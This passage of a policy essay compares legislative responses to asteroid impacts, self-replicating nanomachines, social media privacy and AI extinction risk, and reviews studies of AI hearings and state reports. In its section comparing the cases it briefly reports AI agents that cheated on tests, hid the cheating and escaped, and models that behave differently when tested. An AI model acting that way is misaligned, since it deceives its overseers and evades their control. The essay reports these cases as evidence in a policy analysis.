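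NASA's 1992 search study, *The Spaceguard Survey*, took its name from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. It conceded that the yearly chance of a large impact was extremely small, but argued that the consequences made it prudent to prepare. The greatest risk came from objects more than 1 km across, which could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. *An international program to protect the earth from impact catastrophe* describes the proposed network of six telescopes with apertures of 2 to 3 metres. NASA estimated that they would raise discoveries from a few a month to as many as a thousand, and nearly complete the census in about 25 years instead of several centuries. An asteroid on a dangerous orbit usually makes hundreds of fairly close passes before it hits, so people would probably have decades to respond.

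The danger from asteroids could be expressed as an average number of deaths per year. Specialists in the 1990s commonly estimated that an impact large enough to cause a global famine happens about once in 500,000 years and might kill a quarter of humanity. With six billion people alive, that is 1.5 billion deaths every 500,000 years, or an average of 3,000 a year, more than airliner crashes killed in a typical year. A survey alone can lower this average. If astronomers find 90 per cent of the large asteroids and none is on a collision course, only the undiscovered tenth still adds to the average, which falls to about 300.

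The astronomer David Morrison presented the plan to the committee in 1993. Morrison (2002) recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* that the plan had very little support elsewhere at the time. In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, leaving dark scars as wide as the Earth, and the committee told NASA to plan a ten-year search.

The next hearing, on 21 May 1998, fell between the releases of two Hollywood films about impacts. Dana Rohrabacher, the California Republican who chaired it, opened by praising George Brown, a Democrat, for long pushing the executive branch on asteroids, according to *Asteroids* (1998), a NASA memo. The witnesses did not exaggerate. Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, called impacts a threat to civilisation but told members that "we can still sleep well at night". NASA set a goal of cataloguing 90 per cent of near-Earth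 objects over 1 km within a decade and opened a small office to coordinate the work. It reached the goal in about 2010, about two years late.

### A deadline without a budget

In December 2005 Congress extended the search to objects of 140 metres and gave NASA 15 years to find 90 per cent of them. It named the provision after Brown, who had died in 1999. A 140-metre asteroid could destroy a large city and the region around it, but would not end civilisation. There are about 25,000 of them near the Earth's orbit.

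Congress did not provide enough money for the asteroid search. NASA told members in 2007 that it could not afford a new programme, and in 2009 it was spending about $4 million a year on the search. The National Academies warned in 2010 that NASA could not meet the deadline on that budget.

On 15 February 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, and flying glass injured more than a thousand people. No telescope had detected it beforehand. Committees in both chambers of Congress held hearings within weeks. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, told the House committee that an asteroid of a kilometre or more "could plausibly end civilization". When a member asked NASA's head, Charles Bolden, what he would do about a large asteroid due in three weeks, Bolden advised prayer, to make the point that a defence takes years to prepare.

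The search budget grew to about $40 million in 2014, but NASA's inspector general found that one manager with hardly any staff was running the programme. In January 2016 NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which had a budget of about $50 million that year and about $150 million by 2019. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, the first time people had measurably moved a celestial body. Congress wrote the office into law the same year.

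By the 2020 deadline, about 40 per cent of the 140-metre objects had been found, and the share was still below half in 2025. NASA has committed to launching a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, by June 2028 at a cost of about $1.2 billion. The telescope will need roughly a decade to complete the search, so NASA will probably meet the target in the late 2030s, nearly 20 years late.

### Why nobody changed the subject

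Members of Congress spoke openly about the end of civilisation at the asteroid hearings, and nobody asked how an impact would affect employment. They came closest to changing the subject in October 2002, when votes on Iraq kept interrupting the session. Cowing (2002), in *Asteroid Threat Discussed by U.S. Congress*, noticed that Rohrabacher several times mentioned Saddam Hussein and asteroids in the same sentence. Even then, Rohrabacher was using a familiar enemy to make the asteroid threat seem more urgent, not replacing one danger with the other.

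Astronomers could tell members of Congress how many large asteroids there probably were, how many they had found, and when each of those would next pass. Sceptics could check the figures. NASA already had the expertise, and the Science Committee already oversaw NASA, so no other committee had reason to contest the subject. Rohrabacher's tribute to Brown implies that NASA was never eager, but Congress did not have to create an agency before acting.

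The search was also cheap. Worden (2002), an air force general, told the October hearing that NASA had been spending a few million dollars a year on the problem, out of a total budget of about $15 billion. Nobody stood to lose from a survey, since no company had a business in asteroids to protect, while astronomers wanted telescopes and the weapons laboratories were interested in deflection. Members put very little political effort into the search, which may also be why NASA waited so long for adequate funds.

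The 1 km threshold was a good choice. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about 10 km wide, and a survey designed to find 1 km objects would find another that large long before the survey was complete. Congress put the extinction threat first, and extended the search to objects of 140 metres only when the search for larger ones was well advanced.

### "Gray goo" comes to the committee

The other warning began with Eric Drexler, an engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* imagined machines a few millionths of a millimetre across that could build almost anything atom by atom. Making objects of useful size would take trillions of them, and the quickest way to get that many would be to have them copy themselves. If each machine makes a copy every 1,000 seconds, a single machine becomes about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler warned that self-copying machines that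 escaped and could feed on ordinary matter might consume everything alive, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much wider audience in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species", and that scientists should give up some lines of research. In 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a murderous swarm of such machines.

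Joy did not testify, but staff summarised his essay in the charter, or briefing paper, for a hearing on 9 April 2003, adding that many experts thought his predictions belonged in science fiction. The hearing record is the House Science Committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert of New York, had already introduced a bill to fund nanotechnology and planned to send it to the House floor within a month. He mentioned the fear that tiny robots would turn the world into gray goo, said "That is not a fear I share", and worried that the debate might turn into goo.

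Boehlert reminded the four witnesses that some people still thought fluoride in water was a plot, then asked them for the most serious "legitimate" concern. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI, said the real controversy was over self-replication, which he called "the source of the greatest danger in the world". He compared copying that went wrong to a cancer made of non-biological material. He thought ethical guidelines could prevent accidents, but that deliberate misuse was a much more serious problem and required heavy spending on defences.

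Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, replied that none of the government's research goals involved self-replicating machines and that most academic researchers doubted them. She wanted money to study whether particles small enough to pass into human tissue were poisonous. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a group that promoted Drexler's ideas, asked for unbiased physicists to judge whether such machines were possible. But she opposed any pause, writing that it would be "unilateral disarmament" if democracies held back. Members heard this race argument about nanotechnology 22 years before Ted Cruz built an AI hearing around it.

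Langdon Winner, a political scientist, asked what problem the country was trying to solve by spending so much on nanotechnology. Winner (2003) wrote on his blog that he had been the only witness to question the basic case for it.

### A lunch invitation and a good question

Rohrabacher, who had championed the search for asteroids, was unimpressed. "Am I the only one who is skeptical of the social sciences here?" he asked, and objected to putting sociology majors in charge of engineers. He was alarmed by asteroids but not by self-replicating nanomachines, so the size of the claimed danger can't have decided his reaction. Dealing with asteroids required only more engineering, whereas Joy and Winner were proposing that somebody might tell engineers to stop.

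Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, turned the discussion to AI. He said he had hours of things to discuss and only five minutes, and invited the witnesses to lunch. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe", recalled that the Neanderthals had once met a smarter species, and asked how many years it would be before nanotechnology produced something more intelligent than any human. Kurzweil said 26, which would be 2029, Colvin said 45, and Peterson said 25 to 30. Winner answered, "Actually, I hope never", and the next member talked about genetically modified crops.

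Several members thought European campaigners had frightened the public away from genetically modified crops, which the members considered safe, and that nanotechnology might be next. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, listed nuclear power and stem cells as other technologies harmed by public distrust. Members now treated public fear as the danger, and they saw research into social effects partly as a way to calm people down. British MPs took safety much more seriously in 2026, but they too argued for safeguards as a way to earn trust.

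David Wu of Oregon asked why a tiny self-reproducing machine should be easier to build than a large one, which people had never managed. If such machines were close, he wanted a "red team" to study how they might go wrong. Kurzweil admitted they were several generations of technology away, and Peterson argued that atoms make more uniform parts than anything in a normal factory. Members who doubt a warning can usefully do as Wu did and ask about the mechanism.

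### Four years of money and one study

*Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reports that Sherman and Chris Bell of Texas asked at the committee's session on the bill for 5 per cent of the research money to go to social and ethical questions, the share they said the Human Genome Project had set aside. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which President Bush signed on 3 December, set no fixed share for those questions.

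The act authorised about $3.68 billion over four years, most of it for the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The Environmental Protection Agency's share was about $25 million, or 0.7 per cent. The act's stated purposes include American "global leadership" and industrial competitiveness. One clause required officials to consider ethical and social concerns, including "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", 20 years before Blumenthal read Altman's sentence aloud. Another clause adopted Winner's suggestion of citizens' panels.

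Self-replicating machines appear in a single provision, which required the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to make a one-time study of whether the country needed standards or strategies for developing nanotechnology responsibly. The first topics listed were "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into nature, followed by encryption, defences and AI. Congress also asked for a separate study of whether molecules could assemble themselves into useful products, and wanted both studies by June 2005.

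The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) mentions both Joy's self-replicating machines and Colvin's toxic particles, but focuses on the particles. The committee explained that its analysis of responsible development had concentrated on current research into health, safety and the environment. It found the evidence on toxic particles inconclusive and asked for more research. The report's summary does not mention self-replicating machines.

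On manufacturing, the committee noted that molecules can already assemble themselves into simple materials and devices, but that the process cannot correct mistakes. If, for example, each part had a one in 10,000 chance of going into the wrong place, a device with 1,000 parts would come out perfect about 90 per cent of the time, but one with 100,000 parts would do so about once in 22,000 attempts. More elaborate machinery might overcome this problem, but nobody could reliably predict how well it would work, so the National Research Council called for experiments. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed this call as the most important part of the study. The study came close to the feasibility review that Peterson had wanted, but it examined whether molecular factories could work, not whether they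 could escape control.

The members' scepticism has held up so far, though most of them had made up their minds before the study began. Nobody has built a machine of the kind Joy feared, and in 2004 Drexler himself co-wrote a paper arguing that molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves.

The U.S. Congress has amended the act several times, but officials must still report every year and commission an outside review, now every four years instead of three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, many of the act's provisions have no expiry date, though its funding authorisations ended in 2008. The reporting and review duties have outlasted several changes of majority. However, they apply to a research programme, so the act gave nobody the power to inspect companies, and the reports mostly concern budgets,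 competitiveness and particles.

### Where AI fits

| | Asteroids | Self-replicating machines | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Craters, a past mass extinction, near misses | A theoretical argument | A theoretical argument, plus incidents such as the July 2026 escape |
| What officials can measure | The number, size and orbit of objects | Nothing, until somebody builds one | Computing power and test results, which are proxies for danger |
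| Cost of acting | A few million dollars a year at first | Little for a study, a new industry for a ban | Modest for testing, enormous for a long delay |
| Who objects | Almost nobody | Researchers, investors, members who want growth | Some of the world's richest companies, and people who fear China |
| Agency available in 2026 | NASA | Many research funders | The EU's AI Office; no equivalent with legal powers in Washington or London |

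Politically, AI looks much more like nanotechnology than like asteroids. People expect to get rich from it, rivals abroad are working on it, and the danger would come from a product, so an effective remedy might mean not making the product. In 2003 members could put off dealing with self-replicating nanomachines because the machines were decades away, if they were possible at all. That excuse is weaker for AI. Wu got a vague answer when he asked how the danger would work, but a member who asked the Senate's witnesses the same question in September 2026 could have heard about agents that had already cheated on tests, hidden the cheating and broken out.

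Evidence about AI risk has begun to resemble the evidence astronomers have about asteroids, since an AI system that escapes and is contained is something like a near miss. But nobody can list dangerous AI systems in advance, as astronomers catalogue asteroids, and the computing thresholds in European and Californian law are only a rough substitute. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is one expert's judgement, and more observation may not settle it, because a model, unlike an asteroid, may behave differently when it detects a test.

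The timescales also differ. NASA can miss a deadline by nearly two decades at little risk, because a civilisation-ending impact is very unlikely in any 20-year period. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, about when NEO Surveyor is expected to start its search.

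## Privacy and social media hearings since 2018

Legislators looking for a precedent for AI usually cite social media rather than asteroids or nanotechnology. Most senators at the first AI hearing, in May 2023, regarded social media as the mistake to avoid repeating. Legislators tend to remember that Congress acted too late, but committees were holding hearings on online privacy, the main complaint against social media companies, years before the scandal that made the issue famous. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law, even though the subject was familiar and popular.

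### Eighty-seven million people

In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, made a personality quiz for Facebook that about 300,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also let such apps collect information about users' friends, so the quiz gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg (2018) said that Facebook learned of this from journalists in 2015 and obtained a formal promise that the firm had deleted the data. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the firm might not have deleted it.

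Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, testified at a joint hearing of two Senate committees on 10 April 2018 and before the House Energy and Commerce Committee the next day. The two Senate committees had 44 members, and each had five minutes to question him and no second turn, according to the official record, *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (U.S. Senate, 2019).

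Senators asked about much more than privacy. Dianne Feinstein began with Russian interference in elections, Patrick Leahy asked about hate speech in Myanmar, and Lindsey Graham asked whether Facebook was a monopoly. Ted Cruz accused the company of censoring conservatives, while other senators wanted it to take down more content. In the House, the chairman, Greg Walden, asked "What exactly is Facebook?" and offered five possible answers: a social platform, a data company, an advertising company, a media company or a common carrier (a business like a telephone company that must serve everyone). Each answer would have pointed to a different body of law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Facebook* (2018) records no one settling on one.

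Orrin Hatch, who was 84, asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could sustain a business in which users do not pay. Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." People still quote the exchange to show that legislators don't understand technology, but Hatch plainly knew the answer. He had just said that "Nothing in life is free" and that websites which charge nothing "extract value in some other way". He thought the arrangement was fine as long as companies were open about it.

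### What Zuckerberg promised

Some of Zuckerberg's promises were specific. Facebook would investigate every app that had held large amounts of data before 2014, tell the people affected, and normally give apps only a user's name, photograph and email address. It would have more than 20,000 people working on security and content by the end of the year. It would also give users everywhere the controls that the EU's new data protection law, the GDPR, was about to require.

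Zuckerberg was less useful on legislation. When Graham asked whether he would submit some proposed regulations, he said yes, but Facebook's written answer said it "would be happy to review any proposed legislation and provide comments". The two hearings produced more than 2,000 written questions, according to Facebook's covering letter.

Richard Blumenthal, who five years later chaired the first AI hearings, did not think promises would be enough. He showed that the terms Kogan had submitted to Facebook allowed him to sell the data. He also put in the record a letter from Sandy Parakilas, who had spent sixteen months policing outside developers for Facebook and could not recall a single audit of a developer's data storage. "We have seen the apology tours before," Blumenthal said. He argued that Facebook's business was making money from users' information and that only rules enforced by an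 outside agency would change this.

Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, predicted that instead reporters would write a negative story, the company would apologise, Congress would hold a hearing, "and then nothing happens".

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, used existing law to fine Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. The fine was about an eighth of the company's 2017 revenue. Congress held more hearings, including one in June 2018 that examined Facebook's other partners. The government did not print the hearing's record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cambridge Analytica and Other Facebook Partners*, until 2025.

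### Privacy as control

When Hatch asked which laws would help, Zuckerberg said that "giving people complete control" was the most important principle for Facebook. He meant that users decide who sees each photograph and can delete it at any time. Later he explained the advertising business to John Cornyn of Texas with the example of a shop that wants to sell skis to women. He said Facebook can tell from people's posts which of them are women who ski, and shows them the advertisement without giving the shop their data.

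Users control which other people see a photograph but not what Facebook infers from it, and Facebook makes its money from those inferences. The company can therefore keep its promise to give users complete control without changing how it makes money.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman thinks the whole industry relies on defining privacy as control, which means making "our own choices about what to disclose, when, and to whom". He writes in *Industry Unbound* (2021) that executives used this definition every time at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. Waldman says it is narrow enough for people in the industry to say honestly that they care about privacy while doing little to protect it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) takes up his finding about the Senate hearings in a study of the AI hearings.

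In Entman's terms, the problem becomes a lack of information, the cause is a confusing privacy policy, and the remedy is a clearer policy with a consent button. A company can provide both and collect as much data as before, because most people press the button. Someone who uses 100 apps and websites in a year and needs fifteen minutes to read each policy would spend 25 hours reading, and could then only accept the terms or go without. Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, admitted at a House hearing in June 2026 that he often scrolls past the policies and clicks "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

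Individual control also fits the Cambridge Analytica case badly. Quiz takers had agreed to share their data, but their friends had agreed only in the sense that their settings allowed it, and most of the friends had probably never heard of the quiz.

The alternative is to limit what companies may collect, regardless of what users agree to. Lawmakers call this data minimisation, and it would affect the companies' business model. The bill before the House in June 2026 used the term but let companies collect whatever was reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclosed. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that a company could continue as it pleased by describing its purposes broadly. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since it lets AI developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

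Waldman's count shows what executives said, but not whether they persuaded anyone. The chairmen of both Senate committees talked about informed choice in their opening statements in April 2018, before Zuckerberg spoke. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against the industry, says that strong laws would give users back control. The idea appeals to nearly everyone, which helps explain why executives liked it.

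Committees gave the industry plenty of opportunities to testify. In September 2018 the Commerce Committee heard from AT&T, Apple, Amazon, Charter, Google and Twitter, but no consumer representatives, as the EFF (2018) complained. All six companies wanted a federal law that would override the privacy act California had passed three months earlier. The committee heard from consumer advocates a month later, but the stated purpose of its December 2019 hearing was still to give people more "security, transparency, choice, and control", according to McDermott+'s *Examining Legislative Proposals to Protect Consumer Privacy Data* (2019).

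### Nearly thirty hearings

The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, counted 13 hearings on data privacy in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2023 and 2024. Adding the hearings Waldman counted brings the total to nearly thirty for two committees, though the counts leave out several years.

| Year | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Liability for websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking | Law, signed the day after Zuckerberg's Senate hearing |
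| 2019 | General privacy bill from a bipartisan Senate group | The group split and the parties wrote rival bills |
| 2022 | American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Passed a House committee by 53 to 2 but never had a floor vote |
| 2024 | American Privacy Rights Act | A House committee cancelled its vote |
| 2024 | REPORT Act, which makes platforms report child trafficking and enticement | Law |
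| 2024 | Ban on data brokers selling sensitive data to China and other adversaries | Law |
| 2025 | Take It Down Act, against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes | Law; platforms must remove them within 48 hours |
| 2026 | COPPA 2.0, which extends a 1998 children's privacy law to teenagers | Passed the Senate |
| 2026 | SECURE Data Act, a general privacy bill | House hearing in June |
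| 2026 | KIDS Act, a package on children's safety online | Passed the House by 267 to 117 |

The measures that passed concern children, foreign enemies or victims of sexual abuse. Each targets a culprit nobody in Congress wants to defend, and none threatens advertising sales. Every bill that would have covered ordinary data collection failed or stalled.

Two disputes were the main obstacles to a federal privacy law. Businesses and most Republicans want a federal law to replace state laws, while many Democrats want it to set a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats also tend to want people to be able to sue companies, which Republicans mostly oppose. The bipartisan Senate group hoped to have a bill ready by late May 2019, but Project DISCO's *Senate Commerce Committee Hears Consumer Perspectives on Privacy Legislation* reported "key roadblocks" that spring.

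The 2022 bill compromised on both clauses and came closest to passing. It stalled after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker and a Californian, objected that it would protect Californians less than their own law did. House Republican leaders stopped its successor in 2024. The 2026 bill came from Republicans alone and would override state laws, leaving enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, defended it by saying, "We're competing with China to regulate." Zuckerberg had similarly warned in 2018 that strict rules on face recognition could put America behind Chinese competitors.

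Children's safety had broader support but met a similar obstacle. The Senate had backed a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as eating disorders. The House left it out of the KIDS Act in June 2026, although The Next Web's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026) reports that this was the full House's first vote on children's online safety. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) called the result "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*.

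In September a House subcommittee took up a Republican bill to ban children from social media and replaced the ban with a parental consent requirement, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). The remedy was again control, this time by parents. The bills still pending will expire with this Congress, as will the AI bills.

### The Online Safety Act

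In Britain the Cambridge Analytica scandal helped produce a law. The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, chaired by the Conservative Damian Collins, was already investigating fake news when the scandal broke, and Zuckerberg refused to appear before it. In November 2018 the committee used Parliament's power to demand papers and obtained internal Facebook documents from an American software executive visiting London. In its final report in February 2019, the committee called for a compulsory code of ethics for technology companies and an independent regulator. Two months later the government proposed a legal duty of care for platforms, and in 2021 Collins led a joint committee of both Houses that examined the draft bill.

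The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, under the fourth prime minister to work on it. Platforms must assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to children. Ofcom, which has regulated broadcasting and telecoms since 2003, writes the codes, can demand information, and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Based on Facebook's 2017 revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $4 billion. Ofcom reports to Parliament every year, and fees from platforms fund its work.

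The Act's main duties took effect in 2025, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives, so it meets all four tests of durable oversight. However, it has been through only one change of majority.

The Act's reach is limited, however. In 2022 ministers dropped a proposed duty covering content that is legal but harmful to adults, after Conservative MPs objected that it would restrict free speech. They replaced it with tools that let adults filter such content, which is the control remedy again. The Act also leaves the advertising business to data protection law. Britain's data regulator fined Facebook over Cambridge Analytica, but the old law capped the fine at £500,000, about nine minutes of the company's revenue.

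### Why Britain got further

The British parties agreed on the principle, and Labour's usual complaint was that the bill was too weak and too slow. In Washington, members agreed that Facebook had behaved badly but disagreed about how, as Cruz's and Leahy's questions showed. The constitutional right to free speech also makes it much harder for Congress to regulate what platforms carry.

The UK Parliament had no equivalent of the American dispute over state law, because it regulates internet services for the whole country. That dispute gets worse the longer Congress delays. Only California had a privacy law in 2018, but 22 states do now. Each new state law makes companies more eager for a federal law that would replace it, and gives more members of Congress a local protection to defend.

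Ofcom also already had staff, income and experience of large companies, so Parliament had only to give it more duties. The FTC was in place too, but its main power is to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and it is hard to accuse a company of deception if it discloses what it does with people's data. According to Waldman, the FTC's guidance often adopted the industry's own best practices. Defining privacy as control therefore suited the FTC's powers as well as the companies' interests.

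### What carries over to AI

The privacy hearings are evidence against relying on some advocates' hope that translating the extinction warning into a familiar harm will at least get a law passed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that nine in ten Americans felt they had lost control of their data, and members of both parties said they wanted to act. A legislator who replaces the warning about losing control of AI with a privacy concern could leave the original danger unaddressed and still fail to pass a law.

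Familiar frames can work, since Britain legislated on much the same complaints. The American bills failed over clauses that could also block a bill about extinction. The three AI proposals before Congress in December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place, which avoids Pelosi's objection but denies companies the main thing they want from a federal law. Acting early would help, because only a few states have laws on catastrophic AI risk.

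Britain's third advantage does not extend to AI. Ofcom can fine a platform that refuses to hand over information, but the AI Security Institute can only ask a developer for its model. Parliament would therefore have to create new powers for AI, rather than extend existing ones as it did in 2023.

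## What systematic studies of hearings have measured

Blumenthal's exchange with Altman in May 2023 may be memorable because it was unusual. Researchers can check how typical it was by coding a whole set of documents under fixed rules and counting the results. Several have done this for congressional hearings, members' tweets and state reports on AI, and others have run experiments on public opinion. None set out to measure what happens to extinction warnings, so their results provide only indirect evidence.

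### How committees claim a new subject

Talbert and colleagues analysed every congressional hearing between 1945 and 1986 on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, and interviewed committee staff. Which committees handled each subject changed considerably, even for hearings on bills. Hearings without a bill put pressure on rival committees, as they did over nuclear power, and helped chairs redefine an issue and strengthen their own claim to future bills.

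Hawley's September 2026 hearing fits this pattern, since he used a disaster subcommittee to promote a liability bill that would normally go elsewhere. So a chair may change the subject on purpose. But the four older subjects all had organised opponents by the 1980s, and some had many victims. Chairs may behave differently when a danger has neither.

Sheingate (*Structure and Opportunity*, 2006) studied 30 years of congressional attention to biotechnology and found that committees with broad jurisdictions were more active than those with narrow ones. This helps explain why the Judiciary and Commerce committees have held so many AI hearings. The House China committee has a narrower jurisdiction but has discussed losing control of AI more seriously. This does not conflict with Sheingate's finding, because he measured how much attention committees gave a subject, not what members said about it.

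MacDonald (2023) coded the hearings of the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1969 to 2018 and found that the committee's oversight of agencies fell substantially from the late 1980s. In hearings that weren't about a bill, members spent less time checking what officials were doing and more time examining policies. The study doesn't show whether other committees changed in the same way. If they did, Congress might scrutinize a new AI regulator less than its founders hope.

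### Where senators' ideas came from

Leach marked passages of one to six lines in about 15 hours of testimony from the six Senate Judiciary hearings of 2023 and 2024, then grouped them into themes. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values while competing with foreign rivals. Leach argues that industry witnesses spread these ideas and senators adopted them.

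In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current ones could not. Ten weeks later Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning this limitation.

The second idea matters most for extinction. Blumenthal told the July 2023 witnesses that he didn't think a pause was "going to happen". A senator who believes this will never ask whether a pause would be wise, so the most direct remedy for the danger gets no debate. But Leach goes too far in writing that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider regulation to limit the risks by slowing AI. Both supported licensing in 2023, which could have delayed a dangerous model.

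Leach's examples do not show that senators got these ideas from industry. Cory Booker said in May 2023 that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle. Leach quotes an industry witness, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, using the same image, but Dally testified four months later. Chris Coons worried about Chinese values in AI at the same hearing as Booker, before either of the witnesses Leach quotes on foreign rivalry had testified. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who was there to warn about losing control of AI.

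The witness counts are also inconsistent. Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of them (38 per cent) are labelled only as technology industry. Including those with a second label, such as academia, raises the number to 11, and adding former employees raises it to 13 (62 per cent). The highest figure includes Helen Toner and William Saunders, who came to criticise OpenAI. Leach also does not say how many passages support each idea, so a reader cannot tell how much of the hearings was about foreign rivals.

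Members of Congress might also get their ideas from the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this with 4.9 million public tweets about AI, 1,477 tweets by members and 5,773 *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019. He sorted them by keyword into three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. He asked whether members tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did, using a method that removes long-term trends, since two series that are both rising can look connected even when they aren't.

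| Frame the public used | Rise in Congress's tweets in that frame, in a busy week | Chance of so large a rise if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 73.3% |

A busy week means one standard deviation above normal. Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but has no special influence on ethics. The conclusion about ethics is weak because members sent only about two tweets a week in that frame. A 13 per cent rise is about a quarter of a tweet, and there may be too little data to detect a real effect. People who use the hashtag #AI are also more enthusiastic about the technology than most voters.

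Schiff's ethics keywords include "human control", "humanity" and "threat" alongside words for privacy, bias and unemployment, so a tweet warning that AI threatens humanity counts the same as one about redundancies. This is listing, done by the researcher before the counting starts. Schiff mentions that Department of Homeland Security analysts had used a separate "Threat to Humanity" frame in 2017, but he wanted a small number of frames, which was reasonable for those years. Ethics rose from almost nothing to about half of members' AI tweets, but his figures cannot show whether any of those tweets were about extinction.

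### What state committees left out

By 2025, 31 American states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 had published reports. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks in those reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
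|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |

The state committees' 18 reports discussed jobs and scams roughly as often as researchers do, but none mentioned the central danger in the extinction warnings. If each report had the same 48 per cent chance of mentioning it as a research document, the probability that all 18 omitted it would be 0.52¹⁸, or about one in 130,000. The study's text gives the share of reports mentioning mass harm as 13 per cent, but its table gives 16. The table must be right, because three of 18 reports is 16.7 per cent and no whole number of reports comes to 13.

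The comparison is uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The research documents are in the catalogue because they classify AI risks, so they mention more of them, while many of the state committees were mainly interested in how their own agencies could use AI. The reports don't show whether a committee heard the warning and dropped it or never heard it. A report also doesn't reliably predict what a state does next. California's report, written in 2023 under an executive order from the governor, is one of the 18, and two years later the state passed a law that names loss of control.

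Migineishvili and colleagues were more concerned about ordinary harms. State committees reduced the problem of biased algorithms to requiring companies to assess their models' risks. If a bank's model turns down applicants from poor districts because past lending was unfair, an assessment can detect the pattern, but it doesn't make the lending fairer. Other recommendations amounted to more study. Connecticut proposed a permanent advisory committee, and Vermont advised against any new regulation.

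### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics of the extinction warnings think legislators already hear too much about extinction. The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes some who say that believers obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues more carefully that the extinction story shifts governance towards speculative dangers and leaves decisions to experts. It compares a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, with a manifesto for faster technology by the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute concerned with present harms. Because the paper compares only these three texts, it cannot show what any legislature did.

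Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in America and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

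The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which supported the critics. That result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

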